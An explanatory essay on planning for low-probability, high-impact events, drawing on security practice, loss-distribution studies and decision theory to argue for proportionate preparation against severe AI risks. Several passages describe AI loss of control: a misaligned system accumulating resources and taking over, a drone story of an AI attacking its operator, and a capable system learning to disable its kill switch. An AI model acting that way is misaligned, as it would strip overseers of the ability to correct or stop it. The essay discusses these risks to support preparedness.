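# Preparing for unlikely but severe AI risks: the argument from information security

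## Why security teams plan for events they do not expect

Information security is the work of protecting computer systems and their data from attack, accident and error. Most of it deals with everyday problems such as stolen passwords and failed disks. But security teams also prepare for low-probability, high-impact events, which they judge unlikely in any given year but which would cause severe or irreversible damage. Some security professionals and AI researchers think that governments and AI companies should prepare for the most severe AI risks in the same way. Holding this view does not require thinking that an AI catastrophe is likely.

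Google's handling of email is an ordinary example of the practice. The company stores Gmail messages on disks in several data centres, so that the loss of one building need not destroy anyone's mail. It also keeps copies on magnetic tape, offline. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, explains why the live copies are not enough. A system that synchronises its copies will also repeat a mistaken deletion in all of them, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. A bug in a disk driver is unlikely to affect a tape drive.

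On 27 February 2011, Gmail lost mail that its internal safeguards could not recover. The loss affected about 0.02% of users (Weintraub, 2011, *Google goes to the tape to get lost emails back*). Engineers had never used backup tapes to restore customers' mail on a large scale, but they had simulated such a restore many times, so they could estimate how long it would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data within the estimated time and finished within several hours of the estimate.

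Google also rehearses much larger losses. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes a yearly exercise, lasting several days, in which the company deliberately breaks live systems. One scenario simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the organisers took down a data centre there and disconnected the company's headquarters. The outage broke the systems that check passwords, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

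Google's engineers regard some serious failure as inevitable in the long run, but they can still think any particular disaster is improbable. The Google chapter describes the dangers behind neglected backups as low in risk but high in impact.

### The vocabulary

A *threat* is anything that could cause harm, such as a thief, a flood or a faulty program. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. For an email service, a bug that deletes messages is a threat, and automatic copying is a vulnerability if it spreads the deletion to other copies. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm occurs within some period, usually a year, and *impact* is the damage if it does. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) defines risk as the possibility that an undesired event will occur, and notes that another common definition combines the probability of a harm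 with its severity. The combined definition is more useful here because it lets a team rank an unlikely disaster against a frequent nuisance.

In security, a *control* is a safeguard, such as a lock, a backup, or a rule that two people must approve a payment. (In "loss of control", used below, the word has its everyday meaning.) *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Google's backup tapes left some residual risk. In March 2012 the company discovered that a faulty deletion program had removed about 600,000 audio tracks from its music service. Around 161,000 of them were missing from the tapes because the program had deleted them before the backup ran. Engineers had to find those tracks elsewhere, partly by having users' computers upload them again.

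Controls can act before or after an event. Preventive controls make the event less likely. A *contingency plan* sets out in advance how to detect, contain and recover from an event that prevention has failed to stop. Koessler and Schuett recommend a bow tie diagram, which shows preventive controls against an event's causes and reactive controls against its consequences. Some threats, such as earthquakes, allow only reactive controls, so Google's earthquake exercise is purely contingency planning.

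### The argument in numbered premises

The reasoning that leads from these habits to AI has six steps.

1. Some events that are unlikely in any given year would do unacceptable damage.
2. Low likelihood alone is no reason to ignore such an event.
3. Preparing for it costs little beside the loss.
4. Nobody can improvise an adequate response while the event is under way.
5. Therefore one should prepare for such events, in proportion to their probability and their damage.
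6. Some AI threats fit this description.

If all six hold, someone should prepare for those AI threats too, again in proportion. The argument leaves open who that should be.

The shipping company Maersk is a standard illustration of premise 1. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that destroys data, spread through its network. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had rebuilt all of its computing in ten days, setting up 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* puts the cost at $250 million or more. According to CIO Dive, Snabe said that such a rebuild would normally take at least six months, and that volume fell by 20% while the company worked essentially without computers. Few firms suffer an attack like this in a given year, but official advice now assumes that any of them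 might. The Independent reported in 2025 that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted every organisation, even local coffee shops, to have a plan for carrying on without its IT and rebuilding it quickly. The centre handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before.

Premise 2 guards against the natural mistake of judging a risk by its probability alone. Making backups is dull work with no visible benefit, and the Google chapter concedes that neglecting them can seem pragmatic, as can neglecting most protections against improbable dangers. But an improbable event sometimes belongs near the top of the list when analysts calculate its *expected loss*, which is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. *Disaster Planning*, a chapter by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues in another Google book, advises teams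 to rank risks on a grid of probability against impact and then check the ranking for outliers, since an improbable event may rate as critical because of its potential impact.

Premise 3 is a comparison, so it can hold even when preparation is expensive in absolute terms. Google's exercise occupies hundreds of staff for several days, and it has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Krishnan thinks it is worthwhile because the company finds its weaknesses when it chooses to, with the right people on hand to repair them.

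On premise 4, Robinson and colleagues point out that people who respond to a severe incident have to work fast with limited information, and that they lose the skill without regular practice. Krishnan reports that Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed diesel for its generators, but the usual approvers were unreachable. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

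"In proportion", in step 5, rules out unlimited spending on whatever disaster is easiest to picture. It also rules out spending nothing.

### The AI threats in question

*Loss of control* is one of the three threats that come up most often when people apply this reasoning to AI. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Koessler and Schuett outline the usual account of how this might happen. AI systems do not always do what their developers want, and researchers call this misalignment when the fault lies in the goals a system pursues. A highly capable misaligned system that began accumulating resources might eventually take over and disregard human concerns.

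The other two threats involve people who intend harm. In an AI-aided biological attack, terrorists or other attackers would use an AI system to obtain or create a pathogen or toxin. In an AI-aided cyber attack, they would use one to find weaknesses in software faster than human hackers can and to attack many targets at once. Koessler and Schuett loosely define "catastrophic" harm as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global political order, and most AI-aided crime will fall far short of that.

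These are *speculative AI threats*, meaning severe harms that people argue for mainly from reasoning, tests or early signs because the harms have not happened at full scale. "Speculative" describes the kind of evidence and leaves the probability open. The word fits some of the three threats better than others. Koessler and Schuett already listed cyber attacks among the present uses of language models in 2023, so only the size of the worst case is speculative there. Loss of control has no full-scale precedent. A company assessing its risk of an attack like the one Maersk suffered can look at how often other companies have suffered one. Nobody can do the same for an AI takeover, so calling it "low-probability" is a judgement that people dispute from both sides.

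### The argument in use

In *Marin's Statement on AI Risks*, Marin Ivezic applies the habits of security work to AI. Ivezic is a former chief information security officer who has spent three decades on cyber risks to physical safety, and wrote the piece about a year after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. It opens with a story that a US Air Force colonel told in May 2023 about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator for getting in the way of its mission. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and the colonel agreed that it was closer to a thought experiment. Ivezic accepts the denial, but was more worried by the official assurance that such a thing could never happen because the software's security architecture would contain it. Ivezic argues that no person or institution can make that promise.

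A security professional would dispute any claim that a firewall had eliminated residual risk. Ivezic applies the same reasoning to the "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down in an emergency. It is a critical control, but a capable system might learn to disable it, an attacker might seize it, and using it on a system that runs vital infrastructure could itself cause damage. Having one might also make people careless about other safeguards. Ivezic therefore wants several layers of protection, including independent monitoring of AI systems.

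However, Ivezic's position matches the numbered argument only in part. Ivezic calls unmanaged AI a "clear and present danger", which is a stronger claim than that the event is unlikely but worth planning for. Most of the recommendations concern prevention, which Ivezic considers far more effective than dealing with the consequences. The essay supports premises 1 and 6 but offers much less on contingency planning.

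Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. After the headlines about extinction, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not expect AI to wipe out humanity. He took the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

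The same reasoning is common outside computing. The fullest statement of it here comes from Lee, Preston and Green (2012), in *Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House. Their main case is the ash cloud from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull, which disrupted air travel across Europe in April 2010. They sort rare disasters by how well people have prepared:

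- "Black swans" lie so far outside normal expectation that specific planning is close to impossible, although stronger general institutions still help.
- Events "known and prepared for" include flu pandemics, floods and nuclear accidents, against which governments and firms already spend money.
- Events "known but unprepared for" are those that somebody had identified as a threat, while those responsible did little or planned only for a milder version.

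Governments and industry knew that volcanic ash was a risk before the ash cloud arrived, but their plans covered only about three days of disruption. Many of the businesses the researchers surveyed said that if the disruption had lasted a few more days, they would have needed at least a month to recover.

Lee and colleagues also list reasons why people fail to prepare for a known threat. The threat may seem extremely improbable or politically unimportant. Scientists and decision-makers may not communicate. The damage may seem tolerable compared with the cost of preparing, or so extreme that preparing seems futile. The AI threats above cannot be black swans, because people have described them in advance. Most of these reasons for inaction could apply to them with little change.

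The central question for Lee and colleagues is how specific a plan should be. A plan for one scenario helps only if the real event resembles it. General capacity is useful in many disasters, since evacuation, for example, works much the same after a hurricane or a terrorist attack, but it does not prepare people for what is peculiar to each one. Hodge (2021), in *How to Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, collected similar advice from risk consultants after COVID-19. One of them warned that a company's board will not listen to plans for remote, niche events such as asteroid strikes, and recommended planning for the disruption instead, whatever its cause. That advice suits a cyber attack better than loss of control over an AI system, where the cause of the disruption may keep acting while people try to recover.

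People who plan for unlikely events have long been mocked for it, and the criticism is more serious when the events involve AI. *Editor's view*, a comment on the Chatham House report in the trade magazine Security Buyer, notes that such planners are often dismissed as doomsayers, but argues that planning is a duty when the consequences are severe enough.

Critics object that catastrophe scenarios take up attention, money and political effort that society should devote to likelier harms, such as discrimination by facial recognition systems, disinformation and fraud. If they are right, a precaution that seems minor beside an imagined disaster may still do serious damage by leaving present harms unaddressed.

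## Weighing a rare, severe loss against frequent, small ones

To judge whether preparation costs little beside the loss, a security team has to compare a disaster that may never happen with losses that happen every month. The usual method is to turn each risk into a yearly average, the *annualised loss expectancy* (ALE):

ALE = loss per event × expected number of events per year

The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* defines the loss per event as the value of the asset multiplied by the share of that value that one incident would destroy. If an incident would destroy 80% of the value of a $50 million system, the loss per event is $40 million.

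If a company loses 20 laptops a year to theft, at $3,000 each, its annualized loss expectancy (ALE) for laptop theft is $60,000. If it also has a 1% chance each year of an attack that wipes out all its systems and costs $40 million, its ALE for such an attack is $400,000. That is more than six times as much, although most of the staff will never see such an attack.

Now suppose that offline backups and a rehearsed rebuilding plan would cost $150,000 a year and cut the damage from a wipe-out to $10 million. The precaution has a 1% chance each year of avoiding $30 million of damage, so it saves $300,000 a year on average, twice what it costs. Dividing its cost by the damage it avoids gives the *break-even probability*, above which it saves more than it costs:

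break-even probability = $150,000 ÷ $30,000,000 = 0.5% a year

This figure is often more useful than the ALE, because the company only needs to judge whether the probability of a wipe-out is above or below one in 200 a year, rather than estimate it.

The company's history will not help much with that judgement. If the true probability is 1% a year, the company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a wipe-out, so a manager who refuses the precaution will probably save $1.5 million over the decade and look prudent.

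The method is at least as old as the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which adapted it from the work of Robert Courtney at IBM. Federal agencies were to round every estimate to a factor of ten, with losses ranging from $10 to $100 million and frequencies from 100 times a day to once in 300 years. The Bureau thought this was precise enough for most purposes, and that people could use common sense to estimate the frequency of events with no history. Its example is a payment system with a weakness that would let anyone who knew of it divert cheques to another address. The risk analysis team might assume one fraud every three years if one or two hundred people know of the weakness, and one every hundred days if nearly a thousand do.

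This rounding does no harm with laptops, but it can reverse the decision about a rare disaster. The Bureau's scale has nothing between once in 300 years and once in 30. If the disaster happens once in 300 years, the $150,000 precaution saves an average of $100,000, which is less than it costs, but if it happens once in 30 years, the precaution saves $1 million. The Bureau did allow teams to refine their estimates when choosing safeguards, and they would most need to do so for the rarest events.

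The savings from different safeguards also overlap. In one of the Bureau's examples, one safeguard saves $24,000 a year and another saves $25,000, but adding the first to the second saves only $6,000 more, because both protect against the same threats.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the dollar estimates and rank risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, known as a *risk matrix*. The colour or score of a risk's cell sets its priority. In a common version, the team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the two numbers.

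Suppose the company's matrix assigns a likelihood score of 5 to events that happen more than ten times a year and 1 to events rarer than once in 50 years. For impact, a loss between $1,000 and $100,000 scores 2, and a loss above $10 million scores 5. Laptop theft then scores 5 × 2 = 10, and the wipe-out scores 1 × 5 = 5. The thefts therefore get twice the priority of the wipe-out, even though their expected loss is less than a sixth as large.

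The scores are only ranks. A wipe-out costs about 13,000 times as much as a stolen laptop, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high. The top band also has no upper limit, so an $11 million loss and an $11 billion loss get the same impact score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects such faults and argues for replacing the scores with real quantities and probability distributions.

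The standard critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Tony Cox. According to Cox, a typical matrix ranks fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and without ambiguity. It can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Security teams face roughly this pattern. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, although national and international standards had encouraged their use.

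*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post, explains a theorem of Cox's to project managers. The theorem starts from a few modest requirements. For example, no risk with the top rating should have a smaller expected loss than one with the bottom rating, and a tiny change in a risk should not move it straight from bottom to top. A matrix with at least three ratings that meets these requirements must give the lowest rating to every cell in its least likely band, even where the impact would be catastrophic. This is because the band extends down to a probability of zero, so each of its cells contains some negligible risks.

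Talbot (2018) values matrices for keeping a workshop on track and presenting complicated information at a glance, while accepting that they can mislead, especially when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. A better-designed matrix also avoids some of the errors. The Bureau's 1979 scales rise by factors of ten, and users add the two index numbers instead of multiplying them, which gives the right order of magnitude. Those scales put laptop theft at about $30,000 a year and the wipe-out at about $300,000, which ranks them correctly. A team that keeps a conventional matrix can still check the finished ranking for outliers, as Google's engineers advise.

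### How much protection is worth buying

A break-even calculation tests one precaution at one price, but security budgets are usually adjustable. The best-known model of how much to spend comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm would lose L in a breach and faces a breach probability of v if it spends nothing extra, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the breach probability to S. The firm wants to minimise the remaining expected loss plus the spending, S × L + z, so it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

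For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The reason is easiest to see when each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. The best amount is then ln(kvL)/k. Divided by the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL, which peaks at 1/e. The firm should spend nothing when protection works badly (x below 1), and only a little when it works extremely well, because a small amount then removes most of the risk.

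A firm should therefore not necessarily spend the most on its most vulnerable data, which may be too expensive to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on applying the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% result to a much larger class of functions. Active Cyber (2026) still promotes the 37% result as a benchmark for planning security budgets.

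The $150,000 precaution in the example is a good purchase even though it exceeds the rule's limit of about 37% of the $400,000 expected loss, or $147,000. The rule assumes that a firm can buy protection in any quantity and that the first dollars spent reduce the risk most. But a backup system comes as a package, and half of one may recover nothing. A package is worth buying at any price below what it saves, which here is $300,000, or 75% of the expected loss. Even within the model, relaxing one of the conditions on S lets the best level of spending rise as high as 100% of the expected loss. The 37% limit is a sensible reason not to keep adding ordinary defences, but a weak reason to reject a contingency plan.

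### Heavy tails

So far each event has had one known cost. Real losses vary, and in some fields they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few extreme events make up a large share of the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size m, the probability that a loss is at least x is

(m/x)^a

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer when a is 2, but only about 16 times rarer when a is 1.2.

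If a is above 1, the average loss is m × a/(a − 1). The largest fraction p of events begins at size m × p^(−1/a), and the average within that group is the same multiple, a/(a − 1), of its own starting size. The group's share of all losses is therefore p × p^(−1/a), or

p^(1 − 1/a)

The worst 1% of events cause 10% of all losses when a is 2, about 46% when a is 1.2 and about 80% when a is 1.05. If loss sizes followed an exponential distribution, a common model without a heavy tail, the worst 1% would cause under 6%.

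The formula for the average doesn't work when the exponent a is 1 or less. If a is 0.74, for example, a loss ten times as large is only 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds nearly twice as much to the expected loss as the one before. The average keeps growing as long as larger losses are possible. Real losses are limited, at the very least by the wealth of the world, so the true average is finite. But it depends mainly on what the limit is, and nobody has data on losses near that limit.

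When losses are heavy-tailed, most short records omit the largest events, so the average of past losses will usually underestimate the expected loss.

### What studies of cyber losses find

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) provided early evidence from 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. For incidents affecting more than about 70,000 people, the number of identities stolen per incident followed a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was stable over time and similar for companies, universities, governments and medical institutions. With a tail this heavy, the total number of stolen identities grows faster than in proportion to time, even if attacks become no more frequent. A period ten times as long produces roughly 25 times as many stolen identities, because it tends to include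 larger incidents. Maillart and Sornette also inferred that once attackers are inside an organisation, stealing many records takes little more effort than stealing a few.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed after studying 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015. They tested more than 20 distributions, including the Pareto, and rejected all but the lognormal. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The distribution still produces very large events, but its far tail is thinner than a Pareto's and its average is always finite. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade.

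The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large incidents, whereas Edwards and colleagues fitted incidents of every size, and the largest breaches in their data deviate from the lognormal curve. Those are the breaches that matter to someone planning for rare disasters. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined hacks since 2014 and could not distinguish a lognormal tail from a Pareto tail with an upper limit. It found that the largest hacks were growing, contrary to Edwards and colleagues.

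The number of identities exposed is a poor measure of financial loss, since a breach of a million records need not cost ten times as much as one of 100,000. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 and still found exponents below 1 across business sectors, which means the expected loss is infinite. According to the study, losses of this "infinite mean type" could make cyber risk uninsurable.

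Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) reached a less alarming conclusion from a similar exponent. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, they searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once, and found more than 150. They ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, and estimated a tail exponent of 0.74. Extrapolating from the largest event, the 2023 thefts of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, they estimated that an event 100 times larger should occur about once every 206 years and cost around $200 billion. They regard that as bearable because the world has had two natural disasters on that scale in the past 20 years.

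The $200 billion figure calls for caution. When Henderson and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the estimated interval varied widely, with a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the average. A lognormal curve fitted their data slightly but not significantly better, and would make the extreme event rarer. They also suggest that behaviour may limit the worst cases. During NotPetya, the malware attack that crippled Maersk, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the malware reached them.

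In two large collections of dollar losses, the mean is far above the median. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers publicly reported incidents. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, 23 times as high. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 38,181 US insurance claims with recorded losses from 2019 to 2025. The median was $83,000, and one claim in 40 exceeded $5 million. Verizon did not publish the exact mean but put it in the seven-figure range, so it was at least 12 times the median.

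Public records tend to miss small incidents, while insurance claims leave out uninsured damage and losses above the policy's limit. In Verizon's figures, attacks and failures in widely shared software made up only 2% of claims, but the worst one in 40 of these incidents exceeded $100 million. The true losses were higher because the policies had reached their limits.

The largest losses often share a cause. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) counted 103 extreme losses between 2015 and 2019, worth $18 billion in total, and NotPetya alone accounted for nearly a fifth of that amount. A company that estimates its risk from ordinary incidents will miss most of the damage such an attack could do.

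There is strong evidence that cyber losses are heavy-tailed. It is still unclear whether the tail is heavy enough to make the average meaningless, because the competing curves fit the observed losses about equally well and differ only for larger ones. A team should therefore avoid entering a single "typical" loss into the ALE formula. It can instead calculate the expected loss for several sizes of event, including one larger than any on record, to see how much of the result comes from losses beyond the observed range.

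All of these studies describe kinds of events that have already happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for the most advanced AI systems, analysts cannot yet list the harmful events to which they would assign probabilities. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then price them. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar. In 2024 it had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

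### Ruin

Ruin, a loss with no recovery, takes away the returns of every later year as well as the money lost, and an average of yearly returns leaves this out. Suppose an investment each year has a 99% chance of growing by 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its expected growth is 8.9% a year, but an investor who puts everything into it has only a 37% chance of having any money left after a century, and a 5% chance after three. The average stays high because the few survivors would hold enormous fortunes. It is a reasonable guide for an investor with a thousand such holdings, all independent, but not for an investor with only one.

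The company in the example is closer to the second investor. Its 1% chance of a wipe-out has an ALE of $400,000, the same as 133 stolen laptops a year. The company can pay for the laptops out of its revenue, but if its reserves are $30 million, a $40 million loss may close it.

Insurers have studied this problem since the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg's thesis of 1903. An insurer that charges premiums above the average claim can still fail, because a run of bad luck can exhaust its reserves. If claims have a thin tail, the probability of ever running out of money falls exponentially as the starting reserve grows. It falls much more slowly when the tail is heavy, and ruin then typically comes from a single enormous claim. European rules therefore require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200.

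Estimates of how often cyber incidents ruin their victims differ widely. In the public records that Cyentia Institute analysed for its 2025 study, the worst 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue. Verizon found much smaller losses relative to revenue. Among insured businesses with less than $25 million in revenue, the worst 2.5% of claims cost more than about 7% of revenue. Insured firms may be better protected than others, and insurance records understate the largest losses, but public records overrepresent spectacular cases. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but the gap is too wide for a small firm to estimate its own chance of being ruined.

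The possibility of bankruptcy also gives owners less reason to take precautions. Suppose the company is worth $20 million, so its owners cannot lose more than that. The precaution then reduces their loss from $20 million to $10 million, which saves them an average of $100,000 a year. They will refuse it because it costs $150,000, even though it would save an average of $300,000 when the losses of customers and creditors are included. The owners' break-even probability is 1.5%, three times what it is when everyone's losses are counted. An AI developer whose system could do more damage than the company could pay for would have the same incentive to prepare too little.

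The case for treating ruin as a separate category is strongest for a catastrophe that would end civilisation. When a firm fails, its competitors and most of its customers carry on, whereas such a catastrophe would leave nobody to do so and no outside insurer to spread the loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists often account for ruin by measuring losses in welfare instead of money, because a dollar matters more to someone who has less money. Under some common formulas, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any chance of losing everything, however small, then creates an infinite expected loss of welfare.

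In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found that the same thing can happen even if no one assumes a definite chance of total loss. Let future consumption be e^y times present consumption, so that a very negative y means a disaster. The value of one extra unit of future consumption is then proportional to e^(−ηy), where η measures how much more a unit matters to people who have less. Suppose that y follows a bell curve whose spread analysts must estimate from limited data. Allowing for their uncertainty about the spread fattens the tails, so the probability of a very negative y falls only as a power of its size. But e^(−ηy) grows exponentially as y becomes more negative, which is faster than the probability falls. The expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and society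 should apparently give up almost everything it has to secure a little future consumption.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and did not take the infinity literally. An analyst can always make the answer finite by cutting off the tail or by limiting the value placed on civilisation's survival. Weitzman argued that the result then depends heavily on the cutoff or limit, which can hardly be estimated from data, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be far less precise than it looks.

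William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption nears zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any price to remove a vanishingly small risk of extinction, and no society behaves that way. Nordhaus also found that catastrophic outcomes in the climate model required several things to go wrong together, including a failure to respond, even though governments can observe the warming and change policy.

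Nordhaus seems to be right that the infinity comes from the choice of formula, but Weitzman's worry remains. With a finite limit, the answer depends on the limit, just as the average cyber loss with an exponent of 0.74 depends on a ceiling that nobody has observed. The reassurance that people can change course applies only to slow disasters. Warming takes decades, whereas malware can spread through a company in minutes, and people who lost control of an AI system might not get a second attempt.

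### Pascal's mugging and the smallest probabilities

Expected loss causes another problem when the probability is tiny and the stakes are very large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day, by magic, with an enormous reward. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise is one in a quadrillion (10^15). If the promised reward is worth 10^18 dollars, the expected reward is $1,000, so by this calculation Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

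Anyone can use the same trick to justify any precaution against a threat by describing a large enough disaster, even if the story is almost certainly false.

People have proposed several ways to keep using expected value without giving in to the mugger. One is to believe larger promises less, so that the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows. This often seems right for strangers with incredible stories, but nothing guarantees it in general. Another is to argue that the opposite story may be just as likely. Some other magician might reward people for keeping their wallets, and an emergency shutdown for AI might itself set off a disaster. But the two possibilities no longer cancel out when there is real evidence for one of them. A third is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. A cap blocks the mugger's argument, but near the cap, another catastrophe with millions more deaths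 would count for almost nothing.

The simplest proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men did not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), preferred about one in two quadrillion. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing a particular number between them.

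A threshold has other costs, even if everyone could agree on one:

- It depends on how people describe the risk. The company's 1% chance of a wipe-out is well above Buffon's threshold. Divided into a thousand more specific scenarios, each with a different entry point and date, it becomes a thousand risks of one in 100,000, all of which fall below it.
- It depends on the period. A risk of one in 10,000 a year is far too small to count on any given day, but it amounts to about 1% over a century.
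- It fails when many people apply it at once. If 20,000 firms each run an independent one-in-20,000 risk of starting the same catastrophe, each may ignore its own share, and the chance that at least one of them starts it is about 63%.

The first two problems can be partly solved by grouping related risks and adding them up over a long period before applying the threshold. Solving the third requires someone to look at all the firms together.

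*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, describes a more general difficulty. Someone with a certain prize is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the prize ten times better and reduces the chance of winning it by 1%. Each trade looks worth taking. After a thousand of them, the chance of winning is about one in 23,000, and further trades can make it as small as one likes. Somebody who accepts them all gives up a certain prize for a tiny chance of an enormous one, as the mugger wants. Somebody who stops at some point must refuse a prize ten times better because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. The only other option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series is not, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. Ignoring small probabilities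 amounts to stopping at some point, which may be the least bad choice but is not obviously more rational than the others.

Most security planning doesn't raise these puzzles. A 1% chance of losing every system, for instance, is well above any threshold anyone has seriously proposed. The break-even probability is a rough way to tell when an argument resembles the mugger's. If a precaution breaks even at one in 200, the decision depends on ordinary evidence about how often such events happen, but the case for one that breaks even at one in a trillion rests almost entirely on the size of the imagined disaster.

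Precautions against severe AI incidents can be worth their cost at probabilities that Buffon would have ignored but Monton would not. Suppose that a plan costs $1 billion a year and would halve the damage from a catastrophe that kills three million people. At $10 million a life, a round figure in the range that US agencies use, the plan would avoid $15 trillion of damage if the catastrophe happened, so it would break even at a probability of about one in 15,000 a year. People who work on AI disagree about whether the real probability is higher.

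## Planning when the probability is unknown

A break-even probability only helps someone who can judge whether the real probability is higher or lower. A company can estimate the probability of laptop theft by counting past cases, but counting is much less useful for threats that have never happened and for attackers who change their methods.

### Why past frequencies fail

If a disaster has never happened, its yearly probability could still lie anywhere in a wide range. A company that has gone 30 years without losing all its systems might still face a 9.5% chance of it every year, because at that rate one company in 20 would go 30 years without such a loss. By the same standard, four years without an AI catastrophe, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, rule out only probabilities above about 53% a year. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but AI systems have become far more capable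 in those years.

Attackers make the probability of an attack harder to estimate because they respond to defences. Schneier (2005), in *Movie-Plot Threats*, complained that US officials were defending against specific plots instead of the broad threat of terrorism. Airports banned small pointed objects after the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used small blades, and made passengers take off their shoes after Richard Reid hid a bomb in his. One reader replied that New Orleans will eventually face another severe storm, but that the storm, unlike terrorists, will not switch to a different method because the city has built better levees. A low count of past attacks may only mean that attackers have had easier options.

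### Assuming a breach

Security teams get around part of this problem by supposing that prevention has already failed, a practice they call "assume breach". They might imagine that an attacker has an employee's password, then ask which systems the attacker could reach, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the attacker could delete the backups. They use the answers to choose safeguards that help however the attacker got in, such as dividing the network into sections, limiting what each account can do, and keeping a copy of the data offline.

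The practice splits one unknown probability into two:

chance of a wipe-out = chance of a breach × chance that a breach becomes a wipe-out

The company in the earlier example has a 1% chance of a wipe-out each year. That might be a 20% chance of a breach multiplied by a 5% chance that the breach destroys everything. The 20% depends on the plans of strangers, but the company can test the 5% by hiring people to act as attackers who are already inside its network. If they could have destroyed every system and its backups in half of their attempts, the chance of a wipe-out is nearer 10% than 1%.

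Engineers have a similar habit. Another reader of Schneier's post, who had designed safety-critical systems, recalled having to assume that everything would fail and make sure it failed predictably and safely. When a reader objected to officials' excuse that they "didn't know" how bad Hurricane Katrina would be, Schneier replied that he wanted security that works without such knowledge, because officials will not have it.

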